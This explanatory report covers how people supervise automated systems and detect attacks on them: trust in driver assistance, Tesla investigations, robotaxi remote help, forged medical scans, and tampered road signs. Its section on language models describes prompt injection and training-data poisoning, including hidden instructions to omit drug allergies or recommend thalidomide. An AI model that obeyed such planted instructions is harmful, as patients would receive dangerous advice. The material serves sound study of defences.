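Even professional safety drivers can stop watching the road. Louw and colleagues describe a crash in Arizona in March 2018, in which an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian. The software had classified her as a false detection until the last second before impact. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and brake in an emergency, was watching a show on a phone.

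### What drivers say about trust and what they do

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) found that drivers lowered their trust after each failure but did not then watch more closely. Occasional harmless failures may therefore not keep drivers attentive.

Forty-two students watched short videos of a simulated Level 3 car approaching hazards such as a broken-down truck. Each session had 30 videos. In the first ten, the car always succeeded for half the students and always failed for the other half. In the next 20, the car's accuracy was 95%, 80% or 70% for both groups, depending on the session. Partway through each video, the students said whether they would take over. They then saw what the car did and could change their answer. From the tenth video on, they also rated their trust.

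Stated trust changed quickly. After ten failures, it averaged between 1.6 and 1.8 on a seven-point scale, and one more video raised it to between 3.3 and 3.9. After ten successes, trust started above 5 and fell to about 4.4 in the 80% and 70% sessions. Over the 20 videos, trust was higher when the car was more accurate, and the first ten videos no longer made a significant difference.

The decisions about taking over showed the reverse. The first ten videos had a significant effect on them, but the car's accuracy did not. Students who first saw the car succeed made choices that matched its performance more often, and changed their minds less, than students who first saw it fail. A good first month with a new car might therefore shape a driver's habits long after the driver starts telling people that the system makes mistakes.

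The students may have been rating the clip they had just seen, since their trust dropped after a failed video and recovered after the next success. Their average would then be lower at 70% accuracy simply because they saw more failures. The measure of agreement is also ambiguous, because a student who correctly foresaw a failure counted as agreeing with the car. And choosing an answer during a paused video is very different from grabbing a steering wheel. The study adds to the evidence that trust questionnaires are a poor guide to behavior, but it doesn't establish how long first impressions last on the road.

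Average trust ratings also don't show how much drivers differ. Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, had 70 students supervise a simulated Level 3 car through eight events. Some students received four false takeover requests, while for others the car missed four of the eight hazards. The students rated their trust every 25 seconds, and a clustering program sorted them into 31 "believers", whose trust tended to rise, 23 "oscillators", whose trust swung with the latest event, and 16 "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low or fell. Oscillators had reported the highest trust before the drive. The program also used the type of error each student met, so the groups don't reflect personality alone. But if a carmaker designs its warnings for the average driver, believers may still need more reminders and disbelievers may still switch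 the system off.

### Weeks of use on real roads

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two. In a field trial reported in 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, followed 20 volunteers for four weeks. Ian Reagan and his colleagues gave the volunteers cars with driver assistance and filmed them. After a month, those who drove a Volvo with Level 2 lane centering were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

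This is the same decay as in the commuter example, but it occurred in real traffic and within weeks. The groups were small, and a driver who takes his hands off the wheel may still be watching the road. The drivers also knew a camera was filming them, which probably made them behave better than usual.

### What American investigators have found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, investigates possible defects in stages. It begins with a preliminary evaluation and can move on to an engineering analysis, after which it either seeks a recall or closes the case. In a recall, the manufacturer often just updates the cars' software.

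NHTSA's longest-running case on driver assistance began after Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit parked emergency vehicles. Krisher (2022) reported in *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious* that the case had moved to an engineering analysis. By the time NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it had looked at 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Five to ten seconds is about two to four times the average takeover time in the experiments, so many of these drivers would have had time to act if they had been watching.

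Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software to remind drivers more often to pay attention. Cars with the update also crashed, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened another investigation to determine whether the recall had done enough, according to Weatherbed in *Tesla’s Autopilot is under investigation again following ‘recall’ software update*. Reminders may not restore drivers' habit of watching the road after months of uneventful driving have weakened it.

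A newer case concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that drivers must still supervise. Newsday reports that auto experts and regulators have called the name misleading for that reason. In October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA began to examine how FSD performs in poor visibility. In March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis and listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reported that the investigation grew from 2.4 million to 3.2 million cars.

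NHTSA suspects that Tesla's FSD can fail without warning the driver. FSD should detect when its cameras are blinded and alert the driver, but NHTSA found that it failed to do so in common conditions such as sun glare and fog, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Even a driver who sees the fog can't tell how much of the road the cameras are missing. Tesla has developed an update, but it might have prevented only three of nine crashes, CBT News reports. NHTSA is also investigating reports that cars using FSD ran red lights and turned into oncoming traffic, according to The Drive.

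Krisher notes that NHTSA usually decides within a year of starting an engineering analysis whether to seek a recall. On that timetable, a decision on FSD in poor visibility would come by about March 2027.

Crash counts like these can prove that a type of failure occurs and give investigators examples to study, but they can't show how risky the system is. Nine crashes could be a lot or very few, depending on how many miles people drive in fog and glare with FSD on. The count itself is also uncertain, since Electrek reports that NHTSA thinks Tesla may be under-reporting such crashes. Comparing manufacturers is even harder, because a company whose cars transmit crash data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain.

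### Whether supervised cars crash less

Manufacturers argue that investigators see only the failures. A computer doesn't get tired or angry, and it can brake for a stopped car while the driver is looking at a sign. If automation prevents more crashes of this kind than inattentive supervision causes, drivers are safer with it on.

In the second quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.69 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 963,000 miles driven in Teslas without it. It gave the US average as one for every 702,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures would make driving a Tesla with Autopilot about seven times as safe as driving one without it.

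The main objection is that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose that cars crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles on other roads, and that the automation makes no difference. If drivers use it only on motorways, its crash rate will be one per 4 million miles. If 80% of manual driving is on other roads, the manual crash rate will be one per 606,000 miles. The automation would then appear more than six times as safe as manual driving. These figures are invented, but they show that the type of road alone could explain most of the difference.

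Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they drive manually in snow and heavy traffic, the manual record includes the most dangerous miles. When a driver takes over just in time to prevent a crash, the automated record looks safer because of what the driver did. The comparison with the US average has further problems, because Teslas are newer than the average American car and Tesla counts crashes in which airbags or similar restraints deployed, while national figures come from police reports.

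In June 2026, Senator Markey wrote to NHTSA about similar claims for FSD (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Citing a Reuters investigation, he called Tesla's analysis weak and misleading and warned that such claims may affect how drivers use the system. A driver who believes the car drives several times more safely than he does has a reason to stop checking it.

A fair comparison would match cars, roads, weather and drivers, and would include crashes that happen soon after a takeover. The insurance institute and its sister organization came closer to this in 2024 by comparing Nissans and BMWs with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes. Their result doesn't apply directly to FSD, which does more of the driving, but it suggests that the large benefits in manufacturers' figures may shrink in fairer comparisons. The available evidence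 also doesn't show that supervised automation is more dangerous than manual driving.

### Robotaxis and remote assistants

A robotaxi avoids the problem of declining supervision because its passenger does not have to supervise. The passenger can read for the whole trip without increasing anyone's risk. When the car signals for help, a remote assistant looks at its camera images and answers a question or suggests a path.

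Unlike a driver supervising a Level 2 car, the remote assistant doesn't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, because each request alerts her that she is needed. But she has to understand a situation she hasn't been following from a few screens. Like a Level 3 driver, she also gets no request if the car makes an error with high confidence.

Companies have published little about assistants' workload. In November 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, said that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. On average, 0.3 to 0.8 of an assistant's cars would therefore need help at any moment. If requests arrived independently, two or more of an assistant's cars would need help at once about 4% to 19% of the time. If assistants shared requests across the fleet, a free assistant could take some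 of the overlapping ones.

But requests don't always arrive independently. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many cars from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, sent requests for remote staff to confirm that they could cross. Waymo acknowledged that the surge delayed the answers and added to congestion. As with a faulty software update, the average workload did not indicate how bad the worst case could be.

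Assistants also make mistakes. In January 2024, one of them missed a red light in San Francisco and told a Waymo car to proceed. An oncoming moped rider braked and fell. Calculating an error rate would require companies to publish how many requests their assistants answer and how many they get wrong. The kind of training the industry recommended in August 2026 may reduce such mistakes, but it won't help much if too many cars need the same assistant at once.

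## Attacks on medical decision support and what clinicians notice

An attacker who wants a clinician to make a wrong decision can alter the scan she reads, the language model she consults, or the device or record that supplies her data. Her chance of noticing depends mostly on whether she has evidence the attacker hasn't altered. If someone falsifies the heart rate on a monitor, for example, a nurse can take the patient's pulse by hand, but nothing on the monitor would prompt her to check.

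### Images altered to fool only the software

Adversarial changes to a scan can be too small for a radiologist to notice. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained models to recognize cancer in three kinds of scan and then attacked them. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.004, about one shade in 256 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on chest CT scans, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on brain MRI scans. The models were wrong on most of the altered images, whereas guessing would have been right about half the time.

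A radiologist who opens one of these mammograms still sees the patient's real tissue. Any tumor is as visible as before, and only the software's mark is missing. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) suggests that an expert may easily catch such an attack, because the software's answer doesn't match the image.

In the British eye-tracking study of breast screening, readers were much less likely to find a cancer that the AI had missed when they used its prompts. Radiologists would probably also be less likely to find a tumor that an attacker had made the software miss. Reading the scan before turning on the software's marks reduces this risk. If a hospital lets the software clear scans it classifies as normal without a human reader, nobody will see the tumor.

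A second program can often detect these alterations. For alterations of this size, the best detector Joel and colleagues tested was 100% accurate on CT scans and mammograms and 90% accurate on MRI scans. It did worse when the changes were smaller, although smaller changes were less likely to affect the diagnosis. The detector was trained on examples of closely related attacks, so it may be less accurate on new kinds.

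### Images altered to fool the radiologist too

If an attacker erases a tumor from an image, the radiologist can't find it however carefully she looks. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes this kind of false evidence from the ordinary error of software misinterpreting a real image.

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that adds lung tumors to CT scans or removes them. It uses a *generative adversarial network*, in which one neural network produces fake images and is trained to make them harder for a second network to distinguish from real ones. The program replaces only a small block of the scan and fits the new tissue to its surroundings.

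Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. The table shows the totals of their readings.

| Scan | Readings | Readings that reported cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, unaltered | 30 | 0 |
| Cancerous, unaltered | 30 | 29 |
| Healthy, with tumors added | 90 | 89 |
| Cancerous, with tumors removed | 90 | 9 |

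The radiologists were almost perfect on the unaltered scans, so lack of skill doesn't explain the other results. They agreed that all of the added tumors needed follow-up and that a third called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist mentioned anything abnormal when asked afterward, noting some noise near a single removed tumor.

Checking the scans with software would have made little difference. Mirsky and colleagues also ran them through a prizewinning lung cancer model, which classified all 30 scans with added tumors as cancerous. They describe the model as completely fooled, though their detailed results show that it found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans with tumors removed. Agreement between the model and the radiologists was not evidence of a correct diagnosis, because both relied on the same altered images.

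Independent evidence has to come from outside the altered scan, such as an earlier scan, a blood test or the patient's symptoms. If an attacker adds a tumor to the scan, the patient usually gets more tests. A biopsy that finds only healthy tissue may expose the forgery, but by then the patient has had an unnecessary lung procedure. If the attacker removes a tumor from the scan, the patient gets no further tests, and the error may not be discovered until she falls ill.

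Zhou and colleagues used a similar technique to attack a model that classified mammograms as cancerous or healthy. Of the 363 images that the model had first classified correctly, it misclassified the altered versions of 251 (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases, and adding them worked in 209 of 319. The more reliable attack is also the worse one for a screening program, because it leads to no follow-up.

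### What changes when radiologists know about the attack

Mirsky and colleagues then told their radiologists about the tampering, gave them 20 more scans and asked them to identify fake tumors, real tumors and places where a tumor had been edited out. Before the warning, the radiologists had mistaken nearly every added tumor for a real one. After it, they still did so 60% of the time according to the paper's introduction and 70% according to its results.

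The warning barely helped the radiologists detect removed tumors. In the detailed results, the three radiologists correctly detected a removal in 2 of 30 judgments about removed tumors. They also reported removals at 5 of 23 healthy spots, so their reports of removals were wrong more often than right. They had little confidence in their answers, and Mirsky and colleagues doubted that the radiologists would report such an attack in practice.

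These figures are rough, since each category contained only five scans. The task also changed from diagnosing patients to judging whether tumors were genuine, so the two trials aren't fully comparable. It makes sense that the warning helped more with added tumors than with removed ones, because a radiologist can examine a suspicious tumor for odd texture, but a removed tumor could have been anywhere in the lungs.

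Clumsy forgeries are much easier to catch. In a further test, a simple program pasted a tumor from another patient into each of ten scans. One of the radiologists identified all ten as fake, from signs such as cut-off airways and mismatched noise, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether practice helps radiologists recognize altered mammograms. Five breast radiologists first judged whether each of 436 mammograms, half of them altered, was real. They then studied 100 sets of images, each showing a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between the two. Nobody explained what to look for. Finally, they judged 440 new mammograms, half of them altered.

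| Experience in breast imaging | Altered images identified before practice | Altered images identified after practice | Real images identified before practice | Real images identified after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

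Zhou and colleagues concluded that the practice helped the more experienced readers recognize altered images but made them somewhat worse at recognizing real ones. The gains look smaller when both kinds of image are counted together. On average, the radiologists identified 46% of the altered images before practice and 49% after, while their success with real images fell from 83% to 78%. Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly became better at telling the two apart. The one with 13 years judged more images of both kinds to be altered, catching 14 percentage points more of the altered images but wrongly rejecting 16 points more of the real ones.

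Working slowly didn't seem to help either. Before practice, the two least accurate radiologists took 100 and 136 minutes over the 436 images, while the other three took about an hour or less. Extra effort raises the detection rate only if the image contains detectable signs of manipulation.

The experiment made altered images harder to detect than in practice in some ways and easier in others. The radiologists saw single images at reduced resolution, without the patient's history or earlier mammograms, which would have helped them. But half the images were altered, and the radiologists only had to judge whether each one was authentic. A radiologist with a full list of patients doesn't expect altered images or have time to look for them. The radiologists also didn't diagnose anyone, so the study can't show how many patients would have received a wrong diagnosis.

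### Newer tests with synthetic scans

Detection rates like these go out of date as image generators improve. Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2023) describe earlier tests in *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms*. In one, three radiologists distinguished low-resolution altered mammograms from real ones with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, mainly because the altered images had visible flaws. In a later test with sharper synthetic images, four radiologists averaged 0.54. In another, 55 radiologists could not, overall, tell synthetic mammograms from real ones.

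Anyone can now create a fake X-ray by describing it in plain language. Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine in New York and his colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 154 X-rays, half of them (77) made with ChatGPT. At first the radiologists thought their task was only to rate image quality and make diagnoses. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that some of the images were AI-generated, according to Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

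RSNA's *Alarming New Study* (2026) reports that once the radiologists knew some images were forged, they classified 75% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and didn't depend on years of experience. In the experiments on ordinary wrong advice, experience usually gave some protection. The difference may be that even veteran radiologists, who have seen thousands of tumors, have probably seen very few forgeries.

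The radiologists diagnosed the fake images about as accurately as the real ones, with roughly 92% correct for both, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine. They usually saw in the fakes what the makers intended them to see. A fake image of a broken wrist is useful to a forger only if a doctor sees the fracture.

An attacker inside a hospital would more likely alter a real X-ray than generate one from scratch, and altered X-rays are harder to recognize as fake. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using image generators from OpenAI and Google. The generators either drew a diseased chest from a written description or added the disease to a real, healthy X-ray. Four radiologists judged 320 real and 1,280 synthetic images one at a time. They recognized 56.1% of the images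 drawn from text as fake, but only 34.0% of those built on a real X-ray.

The same radiologists did much better when they could compare a fake with a genuine X-ray. Wang and colleagues showed them the fakes they had missed that were built on real X-rays, each next to a genuine X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79.1% of the time for OpenAI's generator and 84.4% for Google's, with individual scores ranging from 61% to 98%. They knew that one of the two images was fake, so guessing would have given 50%. This suggests that a reference image helps, but the comparison X-rays came from other patients, so the study doesn't show how well an earlier X-ray of the same person would work.

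Synthetic MRI scans seem at least as hard to recognize. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, a study of pituitary tumors, two experienced neuroradiologists recognized 19.3% of synthetic images and wrongly rejected 16.7% of real ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The 16 radiologists in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* rated real brain scans as only slightly more real than generated ones. But the results vary with the generator. In the test described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, radiologists did about as well as those in Tordjman's study.

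### Acting on a suspicion

A radiologist who suspects a forgery will usually be wrong, because forgeries are so rare. In the study by Wang and colleagues, radiologists recognized 34% of the fakes built on real X-rays and wrongly rejected 7.6% of genuine images. If one X-ray in 1,000 on a hospital's system were a forgery of this kind, radiologists with the same error rates would reject about 76 genuine images in every 1,000 X-rays and have a one-in-three chance of catching the forgery. Only about one in 220 rejected images would be fake.

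The actual rate is probably far below one in 1,000, which makes the problem worse. Radiologists would also be less suspicious on an ordinary day than in a test where 80% of the images were fake, so they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more forgeries. Either way, a hospital can't cancel operations whenever an image looks too smooth.

A hospital needs a quick way to check whether a scan has been altered. Mirsky and colleagues say the best method is for the scanner to attach a digital signature to each scan, a code that no longer matches if someone changes the image. The standard format for medical images already supported signatures in 2019, but Mirsky's team hadn't seen any hospital use them. The supplier of one hospital's imaging software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its customers didn't even encrypt scans in transit because it was "not common practice".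 Tordjman's team also recommends signatures, added when the technologist takes the image, along with invisible watermarks (RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*).

If scans are digitally signed, radiologists don't have to spot forgeries by eye, which they do badly. Signatures don't help if the attacker controls the scanner, because the scanner would then sign the false image. In that case, the radiologist can still compare the scan with the patient's earlier scans and symptoms. If it shows a large tumor that wasn't there three months ago, in a patient who feels well, she can repeat the scan on a different machine before anyone operates.

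### Planted instructions in language models

An attacker can make a language model give a doctor wrong advice through *prompt injection*. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 article on health systems, defines this as supplying text that the model should treat as data but instead treats as instructions. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction, such as one to ignore the model's rules and list every patient with HIV. This threatens privacy more than diagnosis. In an indirect injection, someone hides the instruction in material the model will later read, such as a letter or a scan, and the victim is the doctor using the model.

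*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann et al., 2025) reports 594 attacks on four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models interpret both text and images, and all four were vulnerable. In some attacks, the instructions to the model were in the medical image, in text too faint for people to notice easily. Such an image would look normal to a radiologist and still show the real tumor, as in the attacks that fool only the software.

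Patients who ask a model for advice may be at greater risk than clinicians. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models. The planted instructions succeeded in 94.4% of all trials and in 91.7% of those with the most dangerous scenarios. These scenarios included recommending drugs such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to pregnant patients. A doctor would probably recognize that error immediately, but a pregnant patient might not. She has no chart or colleague to check the advice against, though a pharmacist might stop her from getting the drug.

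In a hypothetical case, a patient brings a referral letter that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the model to leave out drug allergies. The doctor asks the model to summarize the letter and the patient's record. The summary is accurate except that it omits a severe penicillin allergy. The doctor relies on the summary instead of checking the record and prescribes penicillin for a chest infection. She would have seen the allergy if she had opened the allergy list herself, because the attacker changed only the summary.

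### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt the model before a doctor uses it. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, replaced part of a widely used training dataset with false medical claims. Replacing 0.001% of the text was enough to make the resulting models more likely to give harmful answers. For an attack on vaccine information, this took 2,000 fake articles, which another language model wrote for about $5.

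The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests of medical knowledge, so a hospital that chose its model by test scores wouldn't have noticed the corruption. The researchers caught 91.9% of the harmful content by comparing the models' answers with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases.

Someone with access to a finished model can get a similar result by training it further on chosen examples. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examines this method alongside malicious prompts and warns that the added training can subtly alter a model's behavior.

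A poisoned model gives the same kind of false answer to everyone who asks about the subject, whereas the instruction hidden in the referral letter affects only one patient. A colleague who looks up that patient without the letter will get a correct answer. Asking a poisoned model again won't expose the error, but a clinician can find it by checking a drug reference book published before the attack.

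### What these experiments show about users

All of these experiments measured what the models wrote, not how many doctors or patients would have followed the advice, so the 94.4% is not the share of patients who would take a dangerous drug.

The closest evidence on doctors comes from the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which doctors scored lower when ChatGPT's recommendations contained deliberate errors. The trial imitated ordinary mistakes, but a wrong recommendation can read the same to a doctor whether the model produced it by mistake or someone planted it. The trial therefore also fairly simulates an attack on doctors who don't suspect one.

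A real attacker might do more damage by choosing errors that are harmful and hard to spot. Doctors would soon notice a model that recommends thalidomide in pregnancy, but they might miss one that recommends slightly too much blood thinner for elderly patients. No published trial seems to have compared obvious and subtle planted errors, or told one group of doctors that their model might be compromised.

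Doctors are also used to seeing language models make mistakes, which makes an attack somewhat harder to recognize. The review of medical deepfakes cites a test of GPT-4V, an early model that could interpret images, in which it described findings that weren't there 258 times in 412 responses. Newer models are better, but a doctor who catches a false finding will still tend to assume it is an ordinary error and correct it. This protects her patient, but the next doctor is still exposed because nobody has looked for the cause.

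### Compromised devices and false records

The first sign that someone has tampered with a medical device may be that a patient gets sicker for no obvious reason. For example, an attacker might make a patient's insulin pump deliver far too much insulin. She arrives at the emergency department unconscious with very low blood sugar. The doctor has seen this many times in patients who skipped a meal or misjudged a dose, so he correctly gives her glucose, and she wakes up. But he hasn't identified the pump as the cause, and an hour later her blood sugar drops again because it is still running.

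Dameff, Selzer and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Cybersecurity Training Through Novel High-Fidelity Simulations*, designed three exercises in which clinicians treated simulated patients whose medical devices had been hacked. They based the attacks on vulnerabilities that researchers had already found. The clinicians did not recognize that a compromised device was causing the patient's condition.

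That isn't surprising or unreasonable, since diabetic patients almost always lose consciousness for ordinary reasons. A doctor can also help without suspecting an attack. If he asks why the glucose isn't working and disconnects the pump, he ends the attack, even if he thinks the pump is merely broken. But he needs to suspect tampering in order to keep the pump as evidence and warn others who use the same model.

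Nurses did better when the false information was on a screen in front of them. In *Behavioral Responses to a Cyber Attack in a Hospital Environment* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2021), 20 intensive care nurses looked after simulated patients while an attack falsified the patient monitors. By the end, 12 had realized that the monitors were wrong. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to nearly 80%.

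The nurses who performed well used non-digital equipment more often than the others and showed fewer signs of stress. A nurse who feels for a pulse or uses a manual blood pressure cuff gets a reading that the attacker can't change. This may be the main reason the nurses did so much better than the radiologists did with removed tumors. Nurses at the bedside can observe a patient's condition continuously, while radiologists often have only the image. The study can't prove that the manual checks caused the better performance, since calmer or more skilled nurses may also be more likely to do them.

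At a security conference in 2018, Dameff and other researchers from the University of California showed that they could alter blood test results while the results were being sent from the laboratory to the patient's record. In a demonstration on a test system, they made a healthy person's results look like those of someone with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. A doctor who trusted the record might start an insulin drip, which could put a healthy patient into a coma or kill her.

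The doctor would see a normal-looking laboratory report and no error message. But the usual treatment includes a bedside test of a drop of blood, whose result would contradict the report. If the bedside meter also sends its result through the hospital network, the doctor should read the number on the meter itself. Any decision support program that uses the false results will repeat the error, as the dosing program did with the altered weights in the earlier example.

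### Whether such attacks happen

Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories. There seems to be no confirmed public case of an attacker altering a scan to change a patient's diagnosis, or of a prompt injection into a clinical language model harming a patient.

The record on devices is similar. In 2017, FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers that a nearby attacker could have reprogrammed. In 2019, it warned that certain Medtronic insulin pumps had a similar vulnerability. In January 2025, FDA and the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that a patient monitor made by the Chinese company Contec contained a backdoor that could let someone control it remotely. In all three cases, FDA said it knew of no patients harmed.

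The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence than it seems that none have happened, because the experiments show that clinicians would often miss one. If an attacker removed a tumor from a scan and the tumor was found a year later, it would look like the radiologist had overlooked it. But this doesn't show that hidden attacks are common, since the same would be true if there had never been one.

A better reason to take the risk seriously is that attackers have the opportunity. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 systems for storing and viewing scans that were reachable from the internet in 2019. In a security test at a working hospital, they connected a small device to the CT scanner's network and used it to intercept and alter scans. People also plant instructions for language models when they have something to gain. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei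 found 17 research preprints containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to judge the papers favorably.

The best argument for the manager's position is that most criminals who attack hospitals want money, and locking the computers and demanding a ransom is a simpler way to get it than altering tumors in scans. Ransom attacks are explicit failures, and they are neither rare nor harmless. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

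*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients insured by Medicare, the public program mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Clinicians lost their records, test results and software and had to treat patients without them, so the harm didn't depend on anyone believing a false image.

A clinician is far more likely to face a blank screen than a forged scan, and treating every scan as a possible forgery would waste time that patients need. But Mirsky and colleagues describe an attack that would combine the two. A criminal alters a few scans, tells the hospital and demands payment to reveal which ones. Even if he had altered only ten of 10,000 scans, the hospital would have reason to doubt them all. Its radiologists could recheck every scan, but judging by how radiologists did when they knew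 about tampering, they would miss most of the removed tumors and question many healthy patients' scans. Unless the hospital had signed the scans or kept copies the attacker couldn't reach, it would have to call patients back and scan them again.

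## Tampered roads and signs and what drivers notice

An attacker who wants to alter a medical scan first has to get into the hospital's systems, but one who wants to deceive a car's camera may need only a printer, because anyone can reach the road. He can put stickers on a stop sign, lay a stained patch on the road, or hang up a picture that the software misreads as a speed limit sign. Unlike a radiologist looking at a forged scan, the driver can usually still read the sign and see the lane correctly, but he has to guess how the software interprets them.

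### From an altered object to a crash

A sticker causes a crash only if the camera captures it clearly and the software misreads it for long enough to make the car move dangerously. The car's other safety systems and the driver must also fail to correct the movement in time.

Many attacks fool part of a self-driving system without changing how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that made a detector miss over 70% of its targets could still fail to affect the driving when the tracking, planning and control software was also running. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, calculated that fooling a lane-centering system in a single camera frame would move a car traveling at 72 km/h sideways by at most 0.3 millimeters, because the system can turn the wheel only at a limited speed.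 An attack on the steering therefore has to work over consecutive frames, even as the car's movement changes the camera's view.

The driver must notice that something is odd, realize that the car will misread it, and decide that it is time to act. These three judgements correspond to the perceiving, understanding and foreseeing that make up situation awareness.

Suppose a car approaches an altered stop sign at 50 km/h. To stop gently, it should begin to brake about 39 meters before the line, so a driver who waits to see whether it brakes learns of the misreading only after that point. An emergency stop takes about 14 meters, plus another 14 if the driver needs one second to react, which leaves him about 0.8 seconds to decide. If he needs 2.5 seconds to react, he has to start reacting almost 50 meters before the line, before the car should have begun to brake, so he would have to act on his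 belief about what the software can recognize.

### What drivers think the software can see

Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, surveyed 100 American car owners online about such beliefs. Few had ever driven an automated car. (Aiping Xiong is not the lead author of the 2021 review.)

Every participant looked at four pictures: a normal stop sign, the same sign with an adversarial pattern on it, a clean local road, and that road with a dirty patch designed by Sato's team. The researchers didn't mention tampering. Participants rated, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), whether the picture showed a stop sign or clear lane lines, and whether a car's AI would recognize them. They also rated how safely a human driver and the AI would each handle the situation.

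Participants noticed the alterations, since they rated the altered pictures much lower than the normal ones. They also trusted the AI less than human drivers. But even for the altered pictures, their ratings of the AI stayed on average above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so they tended to expect it to cope. They had fewer doubts about the dirty road than about the altered sign.

Each participant then imagined supervising an automated car and watched one of two simulated drives lasting about 11 seconds. Forty-three people saw the first, in which the car swerved at the dirty patch and hit an oncoming truck. Twenty-eight of them described an error or confusion in the AI, and 24 mentioned the state of the road. Several mistook the patch for ice or water.

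The other 57 people saw a car overshoot an altered stop sign without hitting anything. In their written answers, 54 said that the car or its AI had stopped at the sign, although 13 thought that the AI had failed to stop or that a person had stepped in. Only three mentioned that the sign was malicious. Twenty-five gave answers suggesting that they didn't see why a driver would need to take over.

On average, neither group believed that an attack had caused what they saw. Both groups said they would take over, and the group that watched the dirty-road video wanted to do so more strongly. But that video ended in a collision, so its viewers already knew that the car would fail.

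The videos may understate what people notice, because the stop sign appeared at a size and angle that could have hidden the pattern. The two road pictures also differed in ways unrelated to the patch, such as the size of the truck. The finding about stop signs has some support from an earlier study by Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022). According to Zhang and colleagues, participants in that study were also more confident than expected that an AI would identify an altered stop sign.

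This confidence is easy to understand. People can read a stop sign with stickers on it, so they may assume that a computer can too. A driver whose car has crossed hundreds of stained stretches of road without trouble also has good evidence that the car can handle stains.

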